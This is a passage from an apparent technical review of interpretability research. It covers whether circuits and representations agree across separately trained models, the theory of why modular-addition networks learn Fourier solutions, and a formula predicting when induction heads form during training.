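A score of 0.70 is hard to judge because unrelated heads do not score zero. For example, one head might always attend to the previous token while another spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. On a text of n tokens, their cosine is √(Hₙ/n), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This is 0.68 for five tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50, although the two heads do quite different things. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply when they lengthened the texts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attributed this to more varied interactions between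 tokens, but part of the fall could come from the measure itself.

The high scores in the first and last layers also call for some caution, because heads there tend to resemble the other heads in their own layer, so almost any of them would make a good match. Heads in the middle layers are more distinctive, which makes the dip there less surprising, but it is just as much of a problem for anyone who wants to explain those heads. Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and found that, in deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's performance. The correlations within each layer were small and noisy, so this is only suggestive.

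The choice of optimizer had a large effect on stability. Bali and colleagues used Adam as their baseline. Switching to AdamW, which adds weight decay, clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only ones, while hardly changing how well they predicted text. The researchers tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to have less stable heads. This correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, although it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. The degree to which transformers share heads therefore depends partly on how they are trained, not only on their architecture.

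Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, was consistently more stable across separately trained models than the attention heads that feed into it, whichever optimizer they used. This would make sense if different sets of heads contributed similar totals. But they measured the stream with a different score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar texts are to one another inside one model with how similar they are inside another. CKA ignores rotations of a model's internal coordinates, while the cosine between attention patterns does not allow for them. The two scores are not on a common scale, so we can't use them to work out how much more stable the stream is.

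### The same algorithm with different heads

Unstable heads would matter less if the heads a model ends up with carried out the same algorithm regardless of which ones they were. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found some evidence of this in the Pythia models (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). They extracted circuits for four simple tasks from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training.

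Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series (such as Friday after Thursday), lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head six layers later gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level throughout.

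To see whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues studied a task in which the model completes sentences about two people. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, as in GPT-2 small, some heads detect the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the other name. Heads in between direct attention away from the repeated name, and copy suppression heads help by lowering its score. For each step, the researchers removed the heads that supposedly carry it out and divided the effect by the effect of removing every head that could have influenced that step. A low ratio would have meant the model was mostly doing something else.

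The ratios were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act directly on the output. They did not shift dramatically when heads changed function, and they were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence for the weak form of universality, because the ratios could easily have fallen. Unlike the larger models, though, the 160-million-parameter model didn't use duplicate token heads. Copy suppression heads helped the Pythia models with this task, whereas in GPT-2 small they had worked against the right answer.

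All the Pythia models share an architecture, a training set-up and a dataset, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to other families or to harder tasks. There are signs that they don't. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Qwen models consistently relied on a few attention heads in particular places, while in other families the relevant information emerged much earlier and was spread over many components. Sun and Toneva's similarity scores had similarly separated GPT-2 from Pythia.

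Models from different families may still have some things in common. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. For a construct such as the "for" loop, Wilam found the neurons that were active on every prompt in a varied set containing it, then removed those that were also active when the word "for" appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The share that remained measured how much of the circuitry was specific to the construct.

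The constructs ranked similarly in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But this share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Someone who had studied only one model could guess fairly well which constructs have dedicated neurons in the other, but would look for them in the wrong layers. The similar rankings may also come partly from the programming languages themselves, since Wilam finds that the share depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, and "for" is equally ambiguous for every model.

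Depth may be a better guide within a model family. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks whether absolute or relative position matters more when models differ in size. Bali and colleagues plotted attention heads from all their configurations by output and found that the heads clustered by relative depth.

The most optimistic result across architectures comes from vision. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports that a few hundred features shared by a pair of large vision models were enough to achieve 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers found these features by training one auxiliary network on both models at once, so some of the sharing could come from that network. It would be useful to know how many shared features the same method finds in two models known to work differently.

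### One model, different inputs

Comparisons like these usually assume that each model has one circuit for each task. Two studies tested this assumption by changing the inputs to a fixed model, and their results at first seem to conflict.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also kept the task fixed, and varied only how common the words in a repeated sequence were. In each of five Pythia models, they ran three circuit searches for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control. The circuits for rare words were systematically larger than those for common words, even though the models seem to use the same mechanism for both. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". Their search method removes connections that have little effect on the output. When two routes do the same job, a slight difference in the inputs can determine which one it removes.

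They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides the problem. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection from a circuit's components, including those the search did not select. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore pass the test largely because of connections that are not part of it.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks, which differed in sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and tested GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Most pairs of circuits failed to transfer in at least one direction. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box, then names the object in a particular box. The Qwen2.5-7B circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93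 for faithfulness on those questions, where 1 matches the full model, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

These results are compatible because the two teams varied different things. A model probably copies rare words the same way it copies common ones, but it might well need a different method to find the eighth object in a list than to find the first. Rai and colleagues also included a copying task, and all nine pairs of its variants transferred in both directions, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

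Another experiment by Rai and colleagues is more worrying for comparisons between models. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for a single circuit using an equal mix of addition problems and questions about boxes. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate ones, so the search had apparently joined two mechanisms, and a high faithfulness score does not distinguish such a circuit from a single mechanism.

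Two teams that study nominally the same task in two models, but with different prompts, could therefore wrongly conclude that the models work differently. Testing every circuit on every variant, in both models, would largely prevent this mistake. It would also show whether the models switch methods at the same point, for example as the list of boxes grows, which would be a more interesting kind of universality than a single matching circuit.

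### Agreement up to a rotation

Two models could also share features but represent them in different coordinates. The residual stream has no natural axes. Rotating it and adjusting all the weights that read from it or write to it to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged, if we ignore some details of how transformers rescale activations. There is therefore little reason to expect separately trained models to use the same axes.

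McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this idea on nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters that differ only in their seed. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed on the others. From the third layer onwards, its reconstructions of their activations were, on average, worse than always guessing the mean. McCann then ran pairs of models on the same text and calculated the rotation R that minimizes

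‖XR − Y‖,

where each row of X and Y holds the two models' activations for the same token. After this rotation, the original autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance in the other models' activations.

McCann's own checks weaken this evidence that the models have the same features. In a much smaller transformer trained on sequences of brackets, the autoencoder explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A good reconstruction may therefore require little more than similar overall statistics. Comparing the activity of individual features is a stricter test. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's activity in one model and in another rose from below 0.1 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, which still leaves a lot of disagreement. In the bracket networks, the weights did not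 line up even after a long search for the best alignment.

Two of the Pythia results are also hard to reconcile. McCann reports that the rotations between models are indistinguishable from random ones. But when each model had its own autoencoder, the autoencoders' features matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 without any rotation. If the models' coordinates were random relative to each other, the best match among about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions should typically be below 0.2. Perhaps the autoencoders began with the same random directions and training barely moved them. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the discrepancy needs an explanation before other researchers rely on its stronger claims. The idea that networks agree up to a rotation is still plausible, and it is a good reason not to compare raw coordinates.

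### Shared neighbours

A looser way to compare models is by which inputs each one represents as similar, regardless of coordinates. The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the view that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in architecture, training data or modality (such as text or images).

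Gröger and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence came from the measures. Larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike, because width can inflate the scores, and so can depth, which adds more layers to compare. They corrected for this with a permutation test. They repeatedly shuffled how inputs were paired across the two models, recalculated the similarity each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

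After the correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, including CKA, but remained for measures based on neighbours. To measure neighbour similarity, a researcher might take 1,000 texts, list the ten closest to each text in both models, and count how many appear on both lists. About 1 per cent would do so by chance. As models get larger, these lists overlap more, but the distances between neighbouring texts do not become more similar.

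Gröger and colleagues call the surviving claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since two models with identical geometry must have identical neighbours, but two models with identical neighbours can differ in geometry. Gröger and colleagues don't know why neighbours converge when distances do not. They also caution that similarity between representations has no true scale, so their method can provide evidence of convergence but not proof.

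Their correction matters for Bali and colleagues' finding that the residual stream looked stable according to CKA. Bali and colleagues compared only models of equal width, so width can't explain why one layer scored higher than another, but it may have raised all the scores. Comparing the scores with a shuffled baseline would test this and take little compute.

Even if two networks represented exactly the same inputs as neighbours, that wouldn't show that they share a circuit. A Clock network and a Pizza network can match in this way and still add numbers differently.

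### Which levels agree

| Level of description | Agreement between separately trained models |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns of single heads | High in early and late layers and lower in the middle, at least in small models; better with weight decay |
| Layer where a mechanism appears | Fairly consistent across seeds; far apart in the two code models |
| Types of head, and when they form | Similar across the sizes of Pythia |
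| Algorithm for a task | Mostly the same across the sizes of Pythia on one simple task; can differ between families |
| Raw coordinates of the residual stream | Poor across seeds |
| Overall geometry of representations | Little evidence of convergence with scale after correction |
| Which inputs are neighbours | Agreement increases with scale, even across modalities |

Agreement between models tends to increase as the description becomes more abstract, and some of that increase is automatic, as with any search for invariants. But Tigges and colleagues' ratios and the corrected neighbour scores could both have come out low, so the agreement in those cases is informative.

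Within a family of language models, the evidence favours the weak form of universality, but the strong form looks false for heads in the middle layers. Between families, even the weak form is doubtful for circuits. A researcher who has explained how one Pythia model does a simple task can reasonably expect to find similar types of head in another Pythia model, but should search for them again because they may be in different places. Applying the explanation to a Qwen model, for example in a safety audit, would be much riskier.

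It is unclear why circuits differ between model families. Two families usually differ in architecture, data and optimizer, so comparing finished models can't show which is responsible. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models that differed only in the optimizer, so they could attribute a change in stability to it. The same design could test how training data affects a circuit, although it would be expensive for models as large as those in the number-comparison study.

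Simon and colleagues count behaviours that recur across systems as evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging, partly because such behaviours clarify which phenomena need explaining. By that standard, theorists have more reason to explain when types of attention head form, or why different large models represent the same inputs as close together, than why a particular head in layer 5 attends where it does.

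## Why does training produce the Fourier solution?

Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds by rotation. It could also have memorized the training answers, and for thousands of epochs it partly did. Both methods answer every training question correctly, so explaining how the finished network works does not explain why training produced it rather than another network that fits the same data.

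In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar distinction. He asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had begun its migration on a particular night in August. One answer is that shorter days and the arrival of cold air set off the flight in a bird that was physiologically ready. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve there in winter, so natural selection favoured those that left. Mayr called the first kind of cause proximate and the second ultimate.

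A circuit is a proximate cause of a network's answers, and the ultimate cause has to come from training. The analogy with evolution is imperfect, because selection acts on a population over generations, while training changes the weights of a single network and is in some ways more like the growth of an embryo.

In a 2022 essay, *Interpretability Creationism*, the machine learning researcher Naomi Saphra argued that interpretability neglects how models develop. Researchers tend to explain each part of a finished model by its apparent use, but a part may be left over from early training or be a by-product of something else. Nanda and colleagues' network contained such leftovers during its long plateau. Someone who inspected only a checkpoint from that plateau would have found memorized answers interfering with a working algorithm, and would have struggled to explain what they were for.

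### A solution exists, and it has the widest margin

The weakest answer is that a Fourier solution exists. In 2023 Andrey Gromov wrote down explicit weights, all cosines, that make a two-layer network add correctly. He also showed that ordinary training produces weights of the same form.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out exactly what such a network computes. Their network gives each candidate answer c the score

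score(c) = Σₘ ξₘ(c) × σ(θₘ(a) + θₘ(b)).

Neuron m has an input weight θₘ for each number, which it uses for both a and b, and an output weight ξₘ for each candidate. The nonlinear function σ is ReLU in most of the experiments and squaring in most of the proofs. After training on addition modulo 23, each of the 512 neurons had a single frequency:

θₘ(a) = α cos(wa + φ) and ξₘ(c) = β cos(wc + ψ), with ψ = 2φ.

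The phases φ and ψ are how far the two waves are shifted. If the neurons square their input, multiplying this out gives three terms. One is cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest at the right answer and contains the square of the Pizza's extra factor. The other two depend on φ, so they cancel across neurons if the phases at each frequency are spread evenly around the circle.

If the neurons are also equally strong and cover all frequencies equally, their outputs for 3 + 5 modulo 23 add up to a score of 10.5 (in suitable units) for the right answer, 8. The numbers 6 and 10, which are twice 3 and twice 5, score 4.75, and every other candidate scores −1.

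This shows that the solution works, but a lookup table works too. Morwani and colleagues gave a stronger answer later in 2023. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all questions, between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, with the total size of the weights held fixed. They proved that a two-layer network of squaring neurons reaches the largest possible margin only if each neuron has a single frequency, the phases match, and every frequency appears somewhere in the network. On this account, the Fourier solution is special because it separates right answers from wrong ones as widely as possible for weights of a given total size.

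The measure of size in that proof is unusual, however. It is

(Σₘ ‖vₘ‖³)^(1/3),

where ‖vₘ‖ is the square root of the sum of neuron m's squared weights. Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its output by eight, so the usual measure would reward a network for putting everything into a few neurons. Cubing removes that advantage. But ordinary weight decay penalizes the usual measure, so the theorem identifies the best network under a penalty that people do not normally use. It also leaves open whether training ever reaches the best network.

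He et al. found a partial link between margins and training. While the weights are tiny, the loss is approximately a constant minus the sum, over all questions, of the right answer's lead over the average candidate. Early training therefore widens an average lead rather than the smallest one.

### How one frequency takes over a neuron

To find out what training does next, He and colleagues analysed gradient flow, an idealized version of training in which the steps are infinitely small. A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Each frequency has an input size α, an output size β and a phase mismatch D = 2φ − ψ. While the weights are small, these approximately follow

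dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

The equations for one frequency in one neuron contain no other neuron and no other frequency. Other neurons drop out because the network's early scores are so weak that every answer has a probability of about 1/p, whatever any single neuron does. Other frequencies drop out because waves of different frequencies cancel when summed over all the numbers. The competition within a neuron then has four steps:

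1. Every frequency starts with a small random size and a random mismatch.
2. The mismatches move towards zero. A frequency whose mismatch starts above 90 degrees shrinks at first, because cos D is negative.
3. Once a frequency is aligned, its size grows roughly in proportion to the square of that size, so a small lead becomes a large one.
4. One frequency dominates the neuron while the others are still small.

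In the third step, frequencies grow at very unequal rates. Suppose two aligned frequencies start with output sizes of 1 and 0.8, and α = √2β for both, a ratio that the equations approach as the weights grow. When the first reaches 100, the second has reached only about 3.8.

Alignment happens early. If α and β start equal, then by the time β has grown by a factor of R, sin D has shrunk by a factor of R(2R² − 1). For example, a mismatch D that starts at 90 degrees has fallen to about 4 degrees by the time β has doubled.

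According to the abstract, initial size and initial phase both determine which frequency wins in a neuron, but the proof covers only phase. It assumes that all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, and shows that the one with the smallest mismatch then wins with high probability. The effect of size is plausible from the equations, and simulations by He and colleagues with different starting sizes and mismatches confirmed it.

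These equations are an advance in prediction. With them, a researcher could in principle calculate every neuron's frequency from its random starting weights, before any training, while someone who knew only the finished networks could not have predicted which frequencies a new seed would produce. He and colleagues illustrate the competition by following one neuron. Forecasting all 512 and counting how many forecasts came true would be more convincing.

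The equations stop applying once neurons are large enough to affect the network's answers. In 2025, Kunin and colleagues proposed "alternating gradient flows" to describe what happens next. Their account divides neurons into dormant and active ones. Each dormant neuron changes to match the remaining error as closely as possible, until one becomes active. The active neurons then reduce the loss together, which changes the remaining error, and the cycle repeats. The loss falls in steps as the network acquires new features.

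For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues derived the order of those steps. The network first learns the frequencies that are strongest in the encoding, the lists of numbers that represent a and b as inputs. This answers one of Woodward's what-if questions, because weakening a frequency in the encoding should make the network learn it later. In the encoding that He and colleagues analysed, all frequencies are equally strong, so the random starting weights determine the order.

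### Grokking as a contest between two forces

Those derivations assume that the network trains on every possible question, which leaves nothing to generalize to. To study grokking, He and colleagues held back a quarter of the questions and added weight decay. They describe three stages:

- Memorization, up to about step 2,200. The pressure to reduce the loss dominates. All the frequencies in a neuron grow, at different rates, so a leading frequency emerges along with a mixture of others that fits the particular training questions.
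- First generalization stage, up to about step 10,000. The weights are still growing, but weight decay now prunes the weaker frequencies, and the test loss drops sharply.
- Second generalization stage. The training loss is almost zero, so weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100 per cent.

The network had already reached about 70 per cent test accuracy in the first stage without generalizing, because it treats a + b and b + a identically and nearly three quarters of the held-back questions had their mirror image in the training set. It failed completely on the rest. It also learned the mirrored training questions first, and around step 1,000 its accuracy on the unmirrored ones fell to zero before recovering.

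Nanda and colleagues also described three phases, but in their account the general method grows mainly after memorization, whereas here a noisy form of it starts during memorization. The two networks have different architectures, so both accounts could be right.

The three-stage account is an interpretation of measurements and has not been proved. The role of weight decay is particularly uncertain, because Gromov's networks grokked without regularization when he trained them to minimize squared error.

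### Deriving the waves from the data

A more basic objection, which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, is that the analysis of competing frequencies presupposes the Fourier basis. In that analysis, He and colleagues began by rewriting the weights as waves, which they knew to do because other researchers had already found waves in trained networks.

Wang and colleagues start from the training data instead. For each first number x, they tabulate how often each second number y occurs with each answer. If the data are complete, the answer is always y moved along by x places, so the table is a constant times a shift matrix S(x). Shifts combine in the same way as additions, and their order doesn't matter:

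S(x)S(y) = S(x + y) = S(y)S(x).

Because of this, all the shifts share a set of eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that a matrix only multiplies by a constant. If a shift by one place multiplies the list q by ω, then q(y + 1) = ωq(y). The list repeats after p places, so ωᵖ = 1. Only waves that complete a whole number of cycles in p places satisfy this, and they form the Fourier basis.

These tables appear in the leading terms of the training equations, so the equations separate by frequency even though nobody chose waves in advance. Within each neuron, the frequency that would grow without limit soonest becomes dominant. If even that frequency would take too long, weight decay shrinks the neuron towards zero.

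The objection doesn't make the earlier analysis invalid. Any set of weights can be written as a sum of waves, but the finding that the waves then evolve separately is substantive, because this would not happen in most other bases. The earlier method does lack a way to choose the right basis for an unfamiliar task. In a small but appropriate test, Wang and colleagues applied their method to a second operation, XOR, and report that trained networks showed the frequency they had predicted.

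The method probably needs substantial changes for the shuffles that Chughtai and colleagues studied. The order of two shuffles matters, so their matrices don't share a complete set of eigenvectors. Irreducible representations would be the natural replacement, but some of these use matrices larger than one by one. The entries of such a matrix can affect one another during training, which would make the competition harder to analyse.

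### What the derivations cover

| Work | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov | Cosine weights can add correctly | Two layers, squaring neurons, enough neurons |
| Morwani and colleagues | Fourier networks have the largest margin | Two layers, squaring neurons, complete data, unusual measure of size |
| He and colleagues | The best-aligned frequency takes over a neuron | Two layers, squaring neurons, complete data, small starting weights, equal sizes across frequencies |
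| Kunin and colleagues | Frequencies appear in order of their strength in the encoding | Two layers, squaring neurons, complete data, vanishingly small starting weights |
| Wang and colleagues | The Fourier basis follows from the data | Two layers, smooth nonlinear function, complete data (with an error estimate for partial or mislabelled data), small starting weights |

Assuming that neurons square their inputs seems fairly safe for explaining which features form. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU in a trained network with squaring or the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. With functions that have no even part, such as cubing, it fell to chance, about 4 per cent. They also calculated that a ReLU neuron with one frequency leaks only a little into others, and that the leak into the rth multiple of its frequency falls roughly as 1/r².

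But squaring neurons train badly in practice. The few with the best starting phases grow so fast that they dominate the output, which undermines the assumption that all neurons are equally strong.

Having only two layers is a more serious restriction. In a two-layer network of this kind, each neuron effectively draws its own frequency. Nanda and colleagues' transformer also had 512 neurons, with 56 frequencies available. If each neuron had drawn its frequency independently and uniformly at random, the chance of all 56 appearing would have been above 99 per cent, but the transformer used only five. Something must have coordinated its neurons, and the embedding is an obvious candidate because all the neurons depend on it and training changes it too.

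Independent draws help explain why shallow networks without a trainable embedding use every frequency, a question McCracken and colleagues left open. Using every frequency also lowers the loss. With 128 neurons of fixed strength and addition modulo 23, He and colleagues calculated an average loss of 1.64 for one frequency, 0.029 for four and less than 10⁻¹³ for all eleven.

The explanation for two-layer networks now passes the test of derivation fairly well, within the stated assumptions. Nobody has derived why the transformer that prompted much of this work ends up with so few frequencies.

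### A physics to go with the biology

Simon and colleagues, who include Kunin, regard results like these as parts of a larger theory they call learning mechanics. This theory would describe how training changes a network's weights, much as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

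Simon and colleagues cite hydrogen as an example of a solvable case that gave physicists intuition about harder ones. In deep learning, the main counterparts to such cases are simplified networks, such as deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first and weaker ones later, which resembles the steps in Kunin and colleagues' account. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that solvable models of fully nonlinear networks, including those for modular arithmetic, do not yet form a unified framework.

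One result from this research helps explain why the derivations assume small starting weights. Very wide networks can train in a "lazy" regime, where the loss falls but the weights barely move and no new features form, or in a "rich" regime, where the weights move a long way and features form.

The scale of the network's output can determine whether training is lazy or rich. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a 200-neuron network learned to imitate a three-neuron one. The larger network's weights hardly moved when its output was multiplied by 30, but they grew and clustered around the smaller network's directions when the multiplier was 0.1. A small start is therefore mathematically convenient and also favours the regime in which there are features to explain. Some researchers also explain grokking as a late switch from lazy to rich training.

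Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to give interpretability two things. One is an account of how mechanisms form. The other is a precise statement of when its working assumptions hold:

- Features correspond to directions in a layer's activations.
- A feature or circuit occupies an identifiable subset of the network's components.
- Each one matters on only a small share of inputs.
- Complex computations consist of simpler, modular ones.

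In return, interpretability researchers would give theorists well-defined phenomena to explain and draw their attention to the structure of data, which theorists have often replaced with something very simple. Modular addition shows that this exchange can work, since interpretability researchers described the waves and theorists then derived a version of them. But interpretability researchers have so far received less than they have given, because the derivations don't yet cover the transformers and language models they mostly study.

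### Is it useful, and should it start from data?

*Quick Paper Review*, a response to the learning mechanics proposal, accepts much of the case that some theory will emerge but doubts that it will be broad or useful. It mainly objects that the research has mostly explained facts people already knew. That is largely true of modular addition, although the XOR result is a modest exception.

The reviewer makes an exception for rules that adjust training settings as networks get wider, which let engineers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. The reviewer says even these rules could have come from experiments or toy models, and engineers report that the academic theory has not helped them with language models. Simon and colleagues are more positive and count these rules among several results already useful in large models.

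The reviewer also sees no hope of using learning mechanics to find the algorithm any particular network has learned, or to audit it rigorously. This is fair for a programme that mainly aims at coarse statistics, but too strong for very small networks, where He and colleagues derived much of the algorithm neuron by neuron.

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* suggests instead that sophisticated theories of learning have had so much trouble connecting to the best language models because the important complexity may be in the data. The commenter's analogy is that almost anything can behave like a gas, whatever the details of its molecules, but the strength at which a piece of metal fractures can depend heavily on the particular sample. What language models learn could be more like fracture strength, with most of the details coming from the data.

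The reviewer replies that data cannot be sufficient either, since a rock doesn't generalize no matter how much data it is given. Researchers have also known since 2016 that networks can fit random labels, so it was already clear that a theory of generalization must refer to the task the network is trained on. And if theories of learning have been of little practical use, it isn't obvious why a theory of data would be more useful.

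Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this dispute. They trained networks on four fifths of all additions, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones, and compared four strengths of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Memorizes correct and random labels; fails on held-back questions |
| 0.0001 | Almost perfect on correct labels, random labels and held-back questions |
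| 0.0005 | Generalizes and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Fails to converge |

The data made waves the natural features, but the learning rule determined whether the network generalized at all. Similarly, changing the attention changed whether the network used the Clock or the Pizza procedure, even though the task stayed the same. A theory based only on data would not account for these differences.

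Simon and colleagues answer the objection by saying that both theories are necessary, and the modular addition results support this. For language models, though, the theory of data may be the harder of the two. In *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher who works in the area and likes the proposal says they have never found a satisfying theory of data. The closest candidate they give is the single-index model, in which the output depends on only one direction in the input. In modular addition, a one-line rule generates every question, and the shift matrices follow from that rule. Nobody has a comparable description of English text from which to derive the features a language model should learn.

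## Can the appearance of induction heads be predicted before training?

Nobody has a full description of English text, but its repetition is easy to measure. A name or phrase that appears once in a document is likely to appear again, and induction heads use this regularity. It may therefore be possible to predict this circuit from a language model's training conditions. Induction heads are also the field's standard example, and the survey by Barez and colleagues uses them as a case study for features, circuits and learning dynamics.

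### How two heads copy

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) first described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied small transformers with only attention layers. The circuit completes "Vera" with "Lind" when "Vera Lind" has appeared earlier in the text. In the token sequence A B C D A, a head in an earlier layer records at B that the previous token was A. At the second A, the induction head finds this record, attends to B and copies its identity forward, which raises B's score as the next token.

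The rule works whatever A and B are, so the model doesn't need to have seen the pair in training. A transformer of ordinary size needs at least two attention layers to implement the rule.

In larger models it is hard to trace the circuit through the weights, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. They write a random sequence of n tokens twice and calculate a head's prefix-matching score,

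[A(n + 1, 2) + A(n + 2, 3) + … + A(2n, n + 1)] / n,

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j, as in Trott's measure. Each term is the attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. A perfect induction head would score 1.

### An abrupt change early in training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. On this hypothesis, some heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones. A head that matches a French word to its English equivalent could help to translate a sentence word by word.

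"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. A large difference means the extra context helps the model predict. In models of every size with more than one layer, most of this difference appeared within a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, which also contained a visible bump in the training loss.

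Nothing in the training schedule changed at that point, and some small models trained on a different dataset behaved the same way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also reports a side effect one would expect from copying. After the change, models became worse at predicting a token when the token before it had previously been followed by something else.

Timing alone is weak evidence, since something other than induction heads could have formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that the bump came at a different time, and found that the heads and the improvement in in-context learning moved with it. They also carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Their own assessment of the combined evidence depends on the type of model:

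| Models | Heads contribute to in-context learning | Heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with layers of neurons | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

The evidence was therefore weakest for the kind of model people use.

### A formula for when the heads form

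Later studies disagreed about the timing, with estimates that ranged from 64 million tokens to several billion. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that much of the variation depends on two settings that developers choose before training starts. The batch size, B, is the number of sequences the model processes before each update to its weights. The context length, C, is the number of tokens in each sequence. Their formula is

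tokens at emergence = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 5.74 and 13.9, which multiply to 46 million tokens. Each update uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads should start to form after about 2,800 updates.

Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens needed by 55 per cent but cuts the number of updates by 23 per cent. Doubling the context length raises the tokens by 30 per cent and cuts the updates by 35 per cent. In effect, under the formula, the appearance of induction heads depends on the number of updates, and an update counts for more when it uses more text, though less than proportionally.

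Aoyama and colleagues fitted the three constants to 35 models. They trained 29 themselves, with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters, and took the other six, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, from the Pythia family. For each model, they plotted the best prefix-matching score against training time, fitted three straight segments to the curve and took the first bend as the point when induction heads emerged. Model size had no detectable effect on this point.

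The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens is 0.986, but even a mediocre prediction of the number of updates would give a high correlation, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B × C, which varied by a factor of about 4,000. A stricter check is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, the formula explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variance, which is still good.

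The evidence that model size doesn't matter is also weaker for larger models. All six Pythia models used the same batch size and context length, so above 350 million parameters the formula has been tested with only one combination of those settings.

Aoyama and colleagues then trained their smallest model with three random seeds at each of six combinations of settings. The results were consistent across seeds, and the averages are close enough to the formula to be useful:

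| Batch size | Context length | Updates predicted | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula overestimates how much longer contexts and larger batches reduce the number of training updates needed for induction heads to form. It predicted that going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens of context would cut the updates by 35 per cent, but the actual cut was 11 per cent. For an increase in batch size from 128 to 512, it predicted a 40 per cent cut, but the actual figure was 16. Both effects seem to level off, and in some runs with long contexts the heads even formed later. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that their formula mainly describes settings below the point where the effects level off, which would seriously limit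 its use for large modern models.

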